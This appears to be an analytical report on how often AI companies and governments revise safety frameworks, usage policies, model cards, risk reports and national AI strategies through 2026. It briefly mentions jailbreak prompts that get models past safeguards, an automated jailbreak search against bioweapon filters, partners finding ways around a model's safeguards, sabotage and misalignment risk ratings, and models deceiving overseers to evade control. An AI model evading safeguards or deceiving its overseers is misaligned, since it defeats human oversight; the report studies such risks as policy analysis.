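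Some rules have moved into the usage policies from elsewhere. OpenAI says its limits on training other models and its national security principles existed before November 2026. The October 2025 usage policies had no separate section on training, so OpenAI seems to have brought the limits in from its contracts or other terms. A rule that moved out of the usage policies would disappear from them and reappear in a help page or the Spec. The clearest recorded moves are into the usage policies, while most of the rules outside them were new when they appeared.

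### What an automated tracker counts

Automated trackers seem to make these revisions easy to count. ConductAtlas (2026), which monitors the terms and policies of 343 platforms, recorded an initial snapshot of OpenAI's usage policies on 11 May 2026 and had logged five changes by 29 July.

| Date logged | Change described |
|---|---|
| 23 May | Edits to the language menu |
| 25 June | List of languages removed from the header |
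| 29 June | Language options displayed above the policy |
| 26 July | Two sentences "modified", though the text before and after was identical |
| 29 July | Edits to the language menu and header |

OpenAI's changelog has no entry for any of these dates. A copy of the page that ConductAtlas saved in July still ended with the October 2025 entry.

Five changes in 79 days is equivalent to about 23 a year. OpenAI changed no duty or permission in those 79 days, and its changelog shows about one revision a year since early 2023. Both figures are correct, but the first mostly counts changes to a language menu. The list of languages disappeared on 25 June and came back four days later, so the software may have captured the same page in two states. ConductAtlas itself rated the 29 June change as low severity and told compliance teams that they had nothing to reassess.

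The tracker's dates need checking as well. Another ConductAtlas record lists 5 March 2026 as the day OpenAI last updated the policy, but that date is missing from OpenAI's changelog. It also lists 10 March as the start of tracking, two months before the "initial snapshot". A cosmetic edit could explain the first discrepancy, but the date would still look like a revision in any dataset built from the record.

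On 27 February 2026, ConductAtlas logged a modification of Anthropic's usage policy, although Anthropic had not changed the policy. ConductAtlas made the entry because the Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk after it refused to remove its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A week later, ConductAtlas logged the removal of a subtitle.

A tracker is still useful for finding changes that a company leaves out of its own changelog, such as the deletion of the military ban in 2024. Filtering by importance removes much of the noise. ConductAtlas has captured five versions of Anthropic's usage policy but marks only one change as important. That is the version effective 12 November, the only one that Anthropic's own history lists for 2026.

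## Model cards, risk reports and safety roadmaps

A new version of a safety framework or usage policy replaces the old one, but a new model card leaves the earlier cards in place. Anthropic, for example, publishes a system card each time it releases a model. An old card can still be accurate because it records what the developer knew on release day. It is useful to check whether every model in use has a card that describes it and whether the developer corrects mistakes.

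Anthropic published at least these cards in 2026:

| Models covered | Date of the card |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | By 10 February |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 | By 25 June |
| Claude Opus 5 | After 15 July |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 | After 14 August |

Based on these dates, Anthropic published a new card every 46 to about 75 days on average, and any card missing from the list would shorten that interval. It also had five versions of its framework in the same year, so it changed a document meant to last for years about as often as it published a new card.

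OpenAI releases models more often, with at least nine since mid-December 2025, counting the variant GPT-6.1 Terra, or one every 39 days on average. Over the same period it revised its usage policies once and did not revise its Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind publishes full test results in safety reports and summaries in model cards.

A company that postpones a model normally postpones its model card too. On 30 November, Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic wanted the six weeks to strengthen its safeguards against unauthorized hacking. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

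### Cards edited after release

Developers edit cards after publication, mostly to fix errors. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview shows that, the day after release, Anthropic corrected two model names, updated an outside research group's findings, and removed a quotation from Claude Opus 4.6 that it had misattributed to Mythos Preview.

In a later correction, on 25 June, Anthropic changed the alignment risk rating in the executive summary of its card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from "low" to "very low" to match the body of the card. The correction matters because many readers read only the summary.

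Seven weeks later, Anthropic raised its estimate of this risk to "low" in its card for Fable 5.1. It explained that recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. Anthropic seems not to have updated the Fable 5 card, since the changelog ends on 25 June. Leaving that card unchanged is reasonable if a card is a record of release day, but anyone who treats it as a current description of the model will read a rating that Anthropic no longer holds.

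### The dispute over Gemini 3 Deep Think

A card can also become outdated when a developer improves a product without calling it a new model. On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3. It scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of symbolic reasoning, while Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent.

In its safety framework, Google commits to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project, which tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and violations of them, asked Google whether it had published any for the new Deep Think. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* gives the group's account of the exchange. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's existing evaluations applied.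 When the group followed up, Google added that it had also run further safety evaluations, and that these had shown the model to be safe for release.

A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had run on a new model from the start. If so, users had access to an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google pointed to the previous model's evaluations.

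The timing makes this plausible but doesn't prove it. The jump in the score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same model can score much higher when it reasons for longer than in ordinary use. Google's two replies could also both be true, since it could have relied on the old evaluations and run some extra ones.

But the first reply missed the point of the clause, which depends on how much an update improves performance, not on the underlying model. An increase of more than 50 percentage points is hard to call immaterial, even on a test that does not measure dangerous abilities. If Google ran the additional evaluations before launch, it may well have kept its promise to evaluate. It did not point the Midas Project to any published results, though, so outsiders had to take its word that it had run them.

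### Anthropic's Risk Reports

When Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026, it introduced two kinds of document that fall between the long-term promises and the cards. One is the Risk Report, in which Anthropic assesses the danger from all its models together and explains whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Its current policy requires a report every three to six months, whether or not the company has released anything. Each report must describe the situation on a stated coverage date no more than 30 days before publication.

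Anthropic published the first report in February and the second on 14 August, using nearly all of the six months allowed between reports. The second report covers the period to 15 July, so Anthropic also used the full 30 days allowed between the end of that period and publication. The third is due by mid-February 2027.

These reports can include models that have no card. The August report disclosed an internal model called Model 2, which the company did not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, while Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent. Someone who read only the system cards would have underestimated the company's progress.

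The policy also requires the reports to discuss departures from the practices described in the previous report, including lapses in safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month lapse covered in the August report. A model card published on release day cannot include lapses discovered later.

A report can be out of date when it is published. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 after the report's August coverage date, according to the LessWrong post *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic*. Mowshowitz thought a month's lag would have seemed fine a year earlier but now "seems like quite a while".

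Anthropic's policy partly deals with this through off-cycle updates. The company must publish an analysis of a single model in two cases:

- when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analyzed in public;
- within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of high-stakes misalignment or automated research than those models.

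A system card counts as a public analysis for this purpose, so it can update the risk assessment between reports. The Fable 5.1 card, for example, includes its own ratings for alignment and automated research.

Anthropic's separate risk report on Mythos Preview exists in two versions. In both, Anthropic calls the overall risk very low but higher than for previous models, and thinks it must speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low. In one version, Anthropic believes it has "an achievable path to doing so". In the other, it sees an achievable path only to "significant improvement", at least for the alignment failures it has already identified in the model. If the narrower wording came later, Anthropic withdrew a general assurance. This might not count as a change under Zhu's method for commitments, because the sentence contains no promise, but it would matter to anyone deciding how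 much to trust the report's conclusion.

### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

The other new document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, is a public list of goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy, nearly all with target dates. GovAI notes that Anthropic calls these goals "ambitious but achievable" and says they are not hard commitments. The company says that missing them would reflect poorly on it.

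Anthropic keeps a log of changes on the Roadmap page, and its *Previous goals* preserves the original wording and target of each goal the company has removed or changed. Together they show what had happened to each goal by 19 October 2026, the date of the latest entry.

| Goal | First target date | Status on 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch experimental security projects | 1 April 2026 | Completed by 2 April and replaced by two specific projects |
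| The two security projects | 15 May and 30 September 2026 | First deadline moved to 30 September; "broadly achieved" |
| Report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | Completed 29 March; no new goal followed |
| Proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Declared complete on 8 July |
| Uphold Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Reworded on 10 July, retired on 19 October |
| Automated search for jailbreaks | 1 January 2027 | Completed 6 October |
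| Automated investigation of attacks | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Records and monitoring of all critical AI development | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Broad security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Open; two areas added on 19 October |
| Policy proposal on embedded evaluators | 15 December 2026 | Added 19 October |
| Policy framework on the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 | Added 19 October |

The clearest success is the search for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. Anthropic had aimed to match the outside researchers who earn rewards for finding them through its bug bounty program. It ran an automated system on the same eight questions about biological weapons, against three generations of safety filters. The system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 combinations of question and filter, and took one or two days, compared with weeks or months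 for the bounties. Anthropic finished 87 days early, and the result met the test it had set in February.

The security projects are harder to grade. One was a small prototype of how Anthropic could work under extreme security, including isolated networks and physical controls. In May, Anthropic postponed the project's first phase by four and a half months to work on broader security improvements, and said that early discussions had left it skeptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. In October it reported prototype environments and an inventory of the controls it needed, but acknowledged that it had done little on physical controls. The grade of "broadly achieved" is fair if the inventory was the main goal.

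Anthropic fell short on part of its Constitution goal. The Constitution is its published account of what kind of entity Claude should be and how it should behave. The goal was to check systematically that Claude's training and behavior matched that account. In February, Anthropic promised to update the public text within 90 days of relevant internal changes. In July, it changed the start of the 90 days to the deployment of a model trained on the changed text, which can be much later. Anthropic called this a clarification, although the change loosened the deadline.

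Anthropic retired the goal in October, 18 days after the target date. It had kept the Constitution public and made interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) part of its alignment assessments. But it had tested its alignment arguments less extensively than it intended, and it had stopped its routine checks of training data because they found nothing that existing reviews missed. That is a sensible reason to drop the checks, but it doesn't explain the shortfall in testing. The archive lists the goal as "retired" with no mention of a missed target.

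The two goals added in October concern policy. In June, Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposed that governments require developers to test their most capable models, engage outside evaluators and disclose risks and incidents. Anthropic counted the framework as fulfilling the earlier goal. By October it thought the proposals focused too much on blocking dangerous deployments, because automated research could make AI progress too fast for safety measures to keep up.

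It therefore set a goal of publishing policy options on the pace of development by 15 January 2027. Explaining why it decided not to propose any would also meet the goal, so it can miss only by publishing nothing. The subject is unlikely to disappear, however, since *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation in November.

The other proposal, on how governments can support evaluators who work inside AI companies, is due on 15 December. Anthropic already has some experience to draw on. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started to give METR staff employee-like access, after METR reviewed several of the company's Risk Reports over the previous year.

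### Whether they keep the framework current

The Risk Reports mostly support the framework. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has a section on changes to the policy since February, including the new thresholds for automated research and for biological and chemical weapons. The reports must also discuss whether Anthropic's models have crossed the framework's thresholds, so the company has to apply the framework to its models at least twice a year.

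The Roadmap now covers some of what the framework used to cover. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, guessed that Anthropic kept the goals out of the policy "because they get updated a lot". The log does show frequent updates, with twelve entries on six dates between April and October. One entry corrects a mistyped date, and five report completed goals. Anthropic last revised the framework on 8 July but has updated the Roadmap on three dates since. If changes to either document count, Anthropic revised its long-horizon text on nine dates in 2026 rather than five.

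This arrangement makes revision easier and also weakens the requirements for it. The board must approve changes to the policy, but for the Roadmap, the policy requires only that Anthropic share it with the board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust and employees, publish a redacted version, and report changes and missed goals in the next Risk Report.

The policy and the Roadmap have also begun to differ. In version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic lists four Roadmap goals among its plans for when AI can automate research. By 19 October it had completed two of them, the security projects and the search for jailbreaks, and retired a third, on alignment assessments. When Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December, it still listed version 3.4 as the newest. Anthropic explains in a footnote to that version that the list only summarizes commitments made elsewhere, so readers have to check the Roadmap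 to learn which plans remain.

Parts of the Roadmap are also out of date. In the October version, Anthropic still described the risk of catastrophic sabotage as "very low (though not negligible)", the same wording as in May, although it had raised its misalignment rating in August. The heading dates the passage to 22 February, which warns readers that it may be outdated. Further down, Anthropic still counted jailbreak testing and alignment audits among "the goals listed above", although it had removed both from the list.

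## How often governments replace their AI strategies

Governments keep an AI strategy longer than most companies keep a version of a safety framework, but not nearly as long as they plan to. The table lists the main strategies of five governments. The last column shows the number of full months until a later text replaced or updated each strategy, or until 5 December 2026 if none has.

| Government | Strategy | Date | Stated horizon | Full months in force |
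|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | New Generation AI Development Plan | July 2017 | 2030 | 112 so far |
| European Union | Coordinated Plan on AI | December 2018 | Investment targets for the 2020s | 28 |
| European Union | Coordinated Plan, 2021 review | April 2021 | Investment targets for the 2020s | 67 so far |
| United Kingdom | National AI Strategy | 22 September 2021 | Ten years | 39 |
| United Kingdom | AI Opportunities Action Plan | 13 January 2025 | 2030, for computing capacity | 22 so far |
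| United States | Executive Order 14110 | 30 October 2023 | None | 14 |
| United States | America's AI Action Plan | 23 July 2025 | Six to twelve months | 16 so far |
| Singapore | National AI Strategy | 2019 | 2030 | About 48 |
| Singapore | National AI Strategy 2.0 | 4 December 2023 | Three to five years | 29 |

Some of these horizons are approximate. The American plan's horizon comes from a law firm's summary, Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*, which reports that officials expected to carry out the plan's policies in that time. The British plan's 2030 date applies only to its target of expanding the state's computing capacity at least twentyfold (SCL's *UK Government issues response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025)). The figures for China and the EU are correct only if no later document has formally replaced the ones listed.

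Five of the nine texts have been replaced, after a median of 29 months. None had reached its stated horizon, and the American order did not state one. Anthropic and OpenAI took between 13 and 16 months to rewrite their frameworks, and only the United States has replaced a strategy about as quickly. The median excludes the Chinese plan, which has not been replaced and has already lasted longer than any other.

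Long-term AI strategies do not always set long-term tasks. The UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) describes a ten-year plan but groups its key actions into those for the next three months, six months, and twelve months "and beyond". The last fixed deadline on that list was in March 2022, almost three years before the next plan appeared. A white paper on regulation, due within six months, came out after 18 months.

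### Changes of government

The American order is the clearest case of an election ending a strategy. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists 78 revoked actions of the previous administration, on subjects from refugees to offshore gas, and contains no assessment of the AI order. The revocation therefore seems unlikely to reflect a judgment that the order no longer suited the technology.

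Trump gave a reason for the revocation three days later, in Executive Order 14179, which describes the earlier AI policies as barriers to innovation. The order (Federal Register, 2025) instructs White House advisers to review everything agencies had done under the old order and to submit an action plan within 180 days. The plan came out on day 181, so for about six months the United States had not replaced the strategy it had revoked. The OECD's database of AI policies attributes the revocation to Executive Order 14179, and so dates it three days late. It also calls that order a "fundamental reorientation" away from risk management.

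The British evidence supports the same conclusion, though less strongly. Labour won the election of July 2024, and that month the new technology secretary, Peter Kyle, commissioned the entrepreneur Matt Clifford to write an AI plan. In the UK Parliament's *Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response* (2025), Kyle connected the approach to AI with the government's promise "to deliver change". Clifford made 50 recommendations, and the government largely accepted them. *Unpacking the UK’s AI Opportunities Action Plan*, a review by the law firm Hogan Lovells, notes a shift in tone from "safety and risk" to "opportunity and growth".

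Three Conservative prime ministers had kept the 2021 strategy, so a new leader from the same party was not enough to end it. But the strategy predated ChatGPT, and any government might have wanted a new one by 2025. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), there were widespread rumours late in the Conservatives' time in office that they would legislate on AI safety, although they had earlier decided against legislation. The election therefore explains the timing of the new plan better than the need for one. Much of the content also carried over. In 2021 the government thought progress depended on people, data, computing power and finance, and the first three are also prominent in the 2025 plan.

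### Renewals

The EU replaced its first coordinated plan on AI in something close to a scheduled renewal. In a February 2020 white paper, the European Commission said it would propose a revision for adoption by the end of that year. The revision appeared about four months late. A new Commission had taken office in December 2019, so political turnover may have contributed to the revision, but the plan kept its name and its purpose of coordinating the member states.

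Singapore also renewed its second strategy. The same party has governed throughout, and Lawrence Wong, who launched the strategy as deputy prime minister in 2023, was prime minister when the government updated it. The digital ministry (MDDI) says in its *Update to Singapore's National AI Strategy* (2026) that it revised the strategy because AI had evolved rapidly and the country had made progress on the strategy's ten "enablers", such as talent and research. The minister, Josephine Teo, told an audience that the update "builds on our experiences and insights" from carrying out the strategy, according to EDB, the country's economic development agency.

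The update came a little before the three-to-five-year period was due to end, so it followed no strict timetable. It was probably prompted by the new National AI Council, which the government set up in February 2026 with Wong as chair. The Singapore Government's *NAIS update* keeps all ten enablers and refreshes the priorities under each, so it is an amendment rather than a rewrite. There is less evidence about how the first strategy ended. *Singapore: The Improbable Nation*, an online history, dates it to 2019. The same party replaced it four years later, which rules out a change of government as the cause but does not show that the replacement was scheduled.

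### Strategies left in place

A government can also leave a strategy in place and act through narrower measures. China's 2017 plan still has four years to run. Since then, Chinese regulators have issued interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, and the State Council has added an "AI Plus" initiative with targets for 2027, 2030 and 2035. The EU has not published a third coordinated plan. Its main instruments since 2021 have been the AI Act, which regulates AI systems by risk, and an April 2025 action plan on computing, data and skills. In both places the older strategy has become less important without being repealed, and "neglect" may be too strong a word for a plan whose aims have moved into other documents.

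The word fits America's AI Action Plan even less well. The government's AI website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, still presented the plan as national strategy in October 2026, after the six to twelve months had passed. *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), from the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, audited all 103 of the plan's recommendations as of 27 August.

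| Status on 27 August 2026 | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Public administrative output completed | 7 |
| Partially implemented | 54 |
| In progress | 9 |
| Not publicly verifiable | 33 |

The audit found the most progress on tasks a department could complete by issuing a document, and the least on tasks that required construction, money from Congress or agreement with other countries. Some of the third it could not verify may be secret, but officials had expected many more than seven completed outputs after 13 months.

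Meanwhile the White House kept issuing new measures, including an order against state AI laws in December 2025, a cyber strategy in March 2026, and Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), in June. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy finds that the administration governs AI mainly through security, infrastructure and procurement, and that the June order puts themes of the Action Plan into practice. These narrower measures carry out the strategy, at least in part, rather than replace it.

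### Rules that agencies and companies must follow now

Operational government rules have a much wider range of lifespans than the companies' usage policies, and politics explains more of the changes.

Guidance to agencies can change simply because the strategy above it did, regardless of what AI systems can do. Order 14179 gave the White House budget office 60 days to bring two 2024 memoranda, on how agencies use and buy AI, into line with the new policy. The office replaced both in early April 2025, about ten days late. The Action Plan, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI laws and policies as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), also directs the National Institute of Standards and Technology to revise its risk management framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that use AI, by removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

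Other rules stayed in force after the change of president. The Wilson Center found that a 2024 framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA still applied to federally funded research. The Action Plan had called for stronger enforcement, but the administration had not published a government-wide replacement.

In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that the previous administration had issued in January. The rule lasted four months, and companies never had to comply with its main requirements. Rescinding it seems to be a major revision, although the Wilson Center says the administration has yet to make any to the advanced chip controls it inherited. Incidents can also lead to export rules, as in June 2026, when the government temporarily restricted foreigners' access to an Anthropic model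 after the company's partners reported ways around its safeguards.

AI policies can change quickly even in draft. The June 2026 order encourages developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access to advanced models before release. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that earlier drafts had 90 days. A count of published versions would miss this two-thirds cut in the time for testing.

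On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in letters, reports, websites and policy documents, as the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) confirms. A word search would find this change more easily than any other, but it was almost entirely cosmetic. The new term covers whatever existing law defines as AI, and old rules and contracts are exempt, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). The change could still become material, because the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress, and a different definition could change which systems the law covers.

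### The timetable of the EU AI Act

The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties were to start in stages. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay the rules for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications, mark school exams or assess loans (Euronews (2025)). Parliament and the member states' ministers adopted the change in June 2026. It took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have applied. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) calls it the first formal set of amendments to the Act.

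| Provision | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Bans on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | – | 2 December 2026 |

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates for high-risk systems, and AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, describes the bans. Lawmakers took 250 days to move from proposal to amended law, while Anthropic corrected an ambiguous threshold in 37 days. The slower pace is not a sign of carelessness, because unlike a company, a legislature has to negotiate in public. But it does mean that changes to legal deadlines need to be announced early.

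Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains the delay. Lawmakers wanted companies to have technical standards and guidelines for putting the Act's requirements into practice before the duties began. The original timetable assumed these would be ready. When they weren't, the dates were out of date, though the duties themselves might still suit the systems.

However, a program that ranks job applicants is just as likely to discriminate while the standards are unfinished. The Act also generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the new duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly, so a later start date allows more systems to qualify. Like Anthropic's longer testing interval, the postponement relaxed a requirement to match existing practice.

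The revision also added bans, which applied 128 days after the amending law came into force, so it was not entirely a retreat. Lawmakers gave companies little time to stop the banned practices, while extending the deadlines for rules that needed preparation.

### Whether long-term safety aims survived

Two pairs of passages from the American documents allow a direct comparison. The earlier passage in each pair comes from Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), and the later one comes from the Action Plan.

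| Aim | October 2023 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous abilities | Standardized evaluations of AI systems, and ways to reduce their risks before use | Evaluation of frontier systems for national security risks, in partnership with developers |
| Human control | Evasion of human control or oversight by deception is one of the dangers that define a high-risk model | A research program on interpretability, control and resistance to attack |

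The later recommendation kept the aim of testing but narrowed it. Both passages address cyberattacks and biological weapons, but the 2023 principle called for understanding the risks of AI systems in general "before they are put to use". The later recommendation covers frontier models and does not require testing before release. The 2023 order also required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, until it was revoked.

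The government has done some of this testing. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the previous administration set up as the US AI Safety Institute, has published evaluations of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2, and a joint assessment of a third, Kimi K3. The Wilson Center could not tell from public records how agencies use the results.

The June 2026 order, issued 498 days after the revocation, brought back early government access to powerful models before their public release. This access is voluntary and mainly for cybersecurity, but it returned to an aim of the earlier order, which the same president had revoked on the first day in office.

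The aim of human control changed more. In 2023 the worry was that a model might deceive its overseers. In the 2025 passage, the starting problem is that nobody can fully explain why a model produces a given output, which makes it hard to use in defense and other settings where lives are at stake. The recommended research would also help with deception, but the main reason given for it is to allow wider use of AI.

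The Action Plan kept less of the order's social aims. One of the order's eight principles covered equity and civil rights, and another covered support for workers. The plan still has a section on workers, which covers training and research into how AI affects jobs. Its clearest instruction on equity is to delete the subject from the risk framework.

Britain also continued its safety work, though more through an institution than through a strategy. In 2021 the government promised to look further ahead for AI safety problems and to work with security officials and researchers on how to "mitigate catastrophic risks". Two years later it founded an AI Safety Institute, which it renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, a month after the new plan came out. The institute worked with the American center to assess Kimi K3.

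## What changes when a safety framework is revised

Comparing the texts clause by clause shows whether a company promised more or less after a revision. Most revisions promise more in some clauses and less in others. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and in the same document took on new duties to report its risks.

### How to sort the changes

Readers can classify a change to a clause by comparing what each version would require the company to do in a situation the clause covers. The new version is stricter if it requires something the old one did not, and looser if it no longer requires something the old one did. It is clearer if the company's duties stay the same and the new wording only rules out a misreading. The change is one of kind if the new version replaces one kind of duty with another, such as a duty to act with a duty to report.

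Readers can apply this test and still disagree, because they imagine different situations. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic amended its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Before the amendment, a model crossed the threshold if it could "significantly help" a capable team make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) instead requires that the model be able to replace one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, from the design of the weapon to its release, but the weapon need only be as damaging as COVID-19. Whether the amendment is stricter depends on which of two kinds of model is developed first. A model that gives useful but partial help might have crossed only the old threshold, while a model that fully replaces the specialist, but only for a weapon on the scale of COVID-19, would cross only the new one.

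Readers may also disagree about what counts as a duty. In 2026 Anthropic dropped the safeguards for its fourth AI safety level (ASL-4), which it had never fully defined. Their removal will seem like a loss to readers who expected a demanding definition, but like little change to those who think an undefined standard binds nobody.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. The detailed procedure was narrower, because if Anthropic could not immediately put in place the ASL-3 safeguards a model needed, it could use interim measures that gave the same assurance. If those failed, it would impose stronger restrictions by replacing the model with a weaker one or, if the problem was security, deleting the model's weights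 (the numbers that make up a trained model). It would also pause training of any equally or more capable model until Anthropic met the ASL-3 security standard. Anthropic expected to rarely need the stronger restrictions.

A footnote in the second version of Anthropic's policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's models would then add little to the danger. Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. GovAI notes that this broadened an exception in the 2023 policy, which applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe.

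Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced an earlier promise with company plans, recommendations for the whole industry, and commitments that depend on competitors. Anthropic expects to carry out the plans regardless of what others do, and they include keeping at least its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. The recommendations are more demanding. One is that a developer whose AI can automate research should be able to argue convincingly that even a state-backed team could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own.

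Only the commitments that depend on competitors still require a delay, and they apply just to "highly capable" models, which could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams.

| Situation when Anthropic has, or will soon have, such a model | What it must do |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
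| Strong evidence that every competitor with one can make that argument | Delay as needed until it matches their overall risk reduction |
| A competitor is close behind or ahead and lacks strong safeguards | No duty to delay |

A single careless competitor can release Anthropic from the duty to delay, unless Anthropic has a clear lead. The company expects that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in and will have to use its judgment. For biological weapons, the policy does not require Anthropic to delay until protections stronger than ASL-3 are ready, even if every competitor has them. Anthropic promises only a "significant effort" to match a competitor's better safeguard when it could do so at similar or lower cost.

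The rewrite changed much more than the pause. The main changes sort as follows.

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Withdraw the model or pause training | Delay only in two competitive situations | Looser |
| ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons | A duty, unless a competitor lacked equivalents | A duty whatever competitors do | Stricter |
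| Security against theft by states | A duty once AI dramatically accelerates research | A recommendation to the industry | Looser |
| AI that can do an entry-level researcher's job | A written case that risks are acceptable | No separate threshold | Looser |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Included | Not included | Looser |
| Assessment of risk | Reports on a model's abilities and safeguards | Risk Reports on all public models and some internal ones | Changed in kind |
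| Outside review | Input from experts | Full public review of a heavily redacted report on a highly capable model | Stricter |
| Staff complaints about violations | Sent to one officer, with a route to the board | Choice of recipients, and quarterly updates to the board | Stricter |

Most of the looser clauses concern what Anthropic must do about a danger, and most of the stricter ones concern what it must disclose and who may check it. GovAI's analysis describes a first reaction that was "rather negative" but became more positive with study, largely because of the new reporting. It also says that Anthropic did not lower its existing protections. That is true of the ASL-3 safeguards, but Anthropic dropped the duties attached to nuclear weapons and entry-level research.

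On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was "becoming increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed the research threshold. Under the policy then in force, a model counted as having crossed if Anthropic could not rule it out. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold. The public probably lost little information, because Anthropic had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold and had published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. But the change ended the requirement that Anthropic show it had reduced such risks to an acceptable level.

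### OpenAI's 2025 version

OpenAI's April 2025 rewrite also loosened some requirements. The beta version had tracked persuasion, a model's ability to change people's beliefs or behavior, as one of four risks, and a high enough rating could block a release. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and said it would instead rely on its Model Spec, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

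OpenAI's revision moved persuasion risk from a long-horizon document to operational ones. The operational rules can govern what customers do with a persuasive model and how the model should answer them. But they set no level of persuasive ability at which OpenAI must hold a model back, so the revision loosens the constraints on a future model far more persuasive than today's. It may make little difference for everyday misuse.

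The new version also allowed OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. To make such a change, OpenAI must confirm that this has happened, acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

Anthropic had included a similar exception in its policy six months earlier. OpenAI's is narrower because it requires the other developer to have acted already, while Anthropic could rely on a competitor that was about to pass a threshold. OpenAI also kept a rule requiring it to halt development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. The exception loosened OpenAI's duties, but much less than Anthropic's later rewrite loosened its own.

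### Google DeepMind's version 3.1

Google DeepMind's April 2026 amendment, by contrast, made its framework stricter. It added capability levels that a model reaches before the existing critical ones, and it raised a security standard. The company therefore has to respond sooner and protect its models better.

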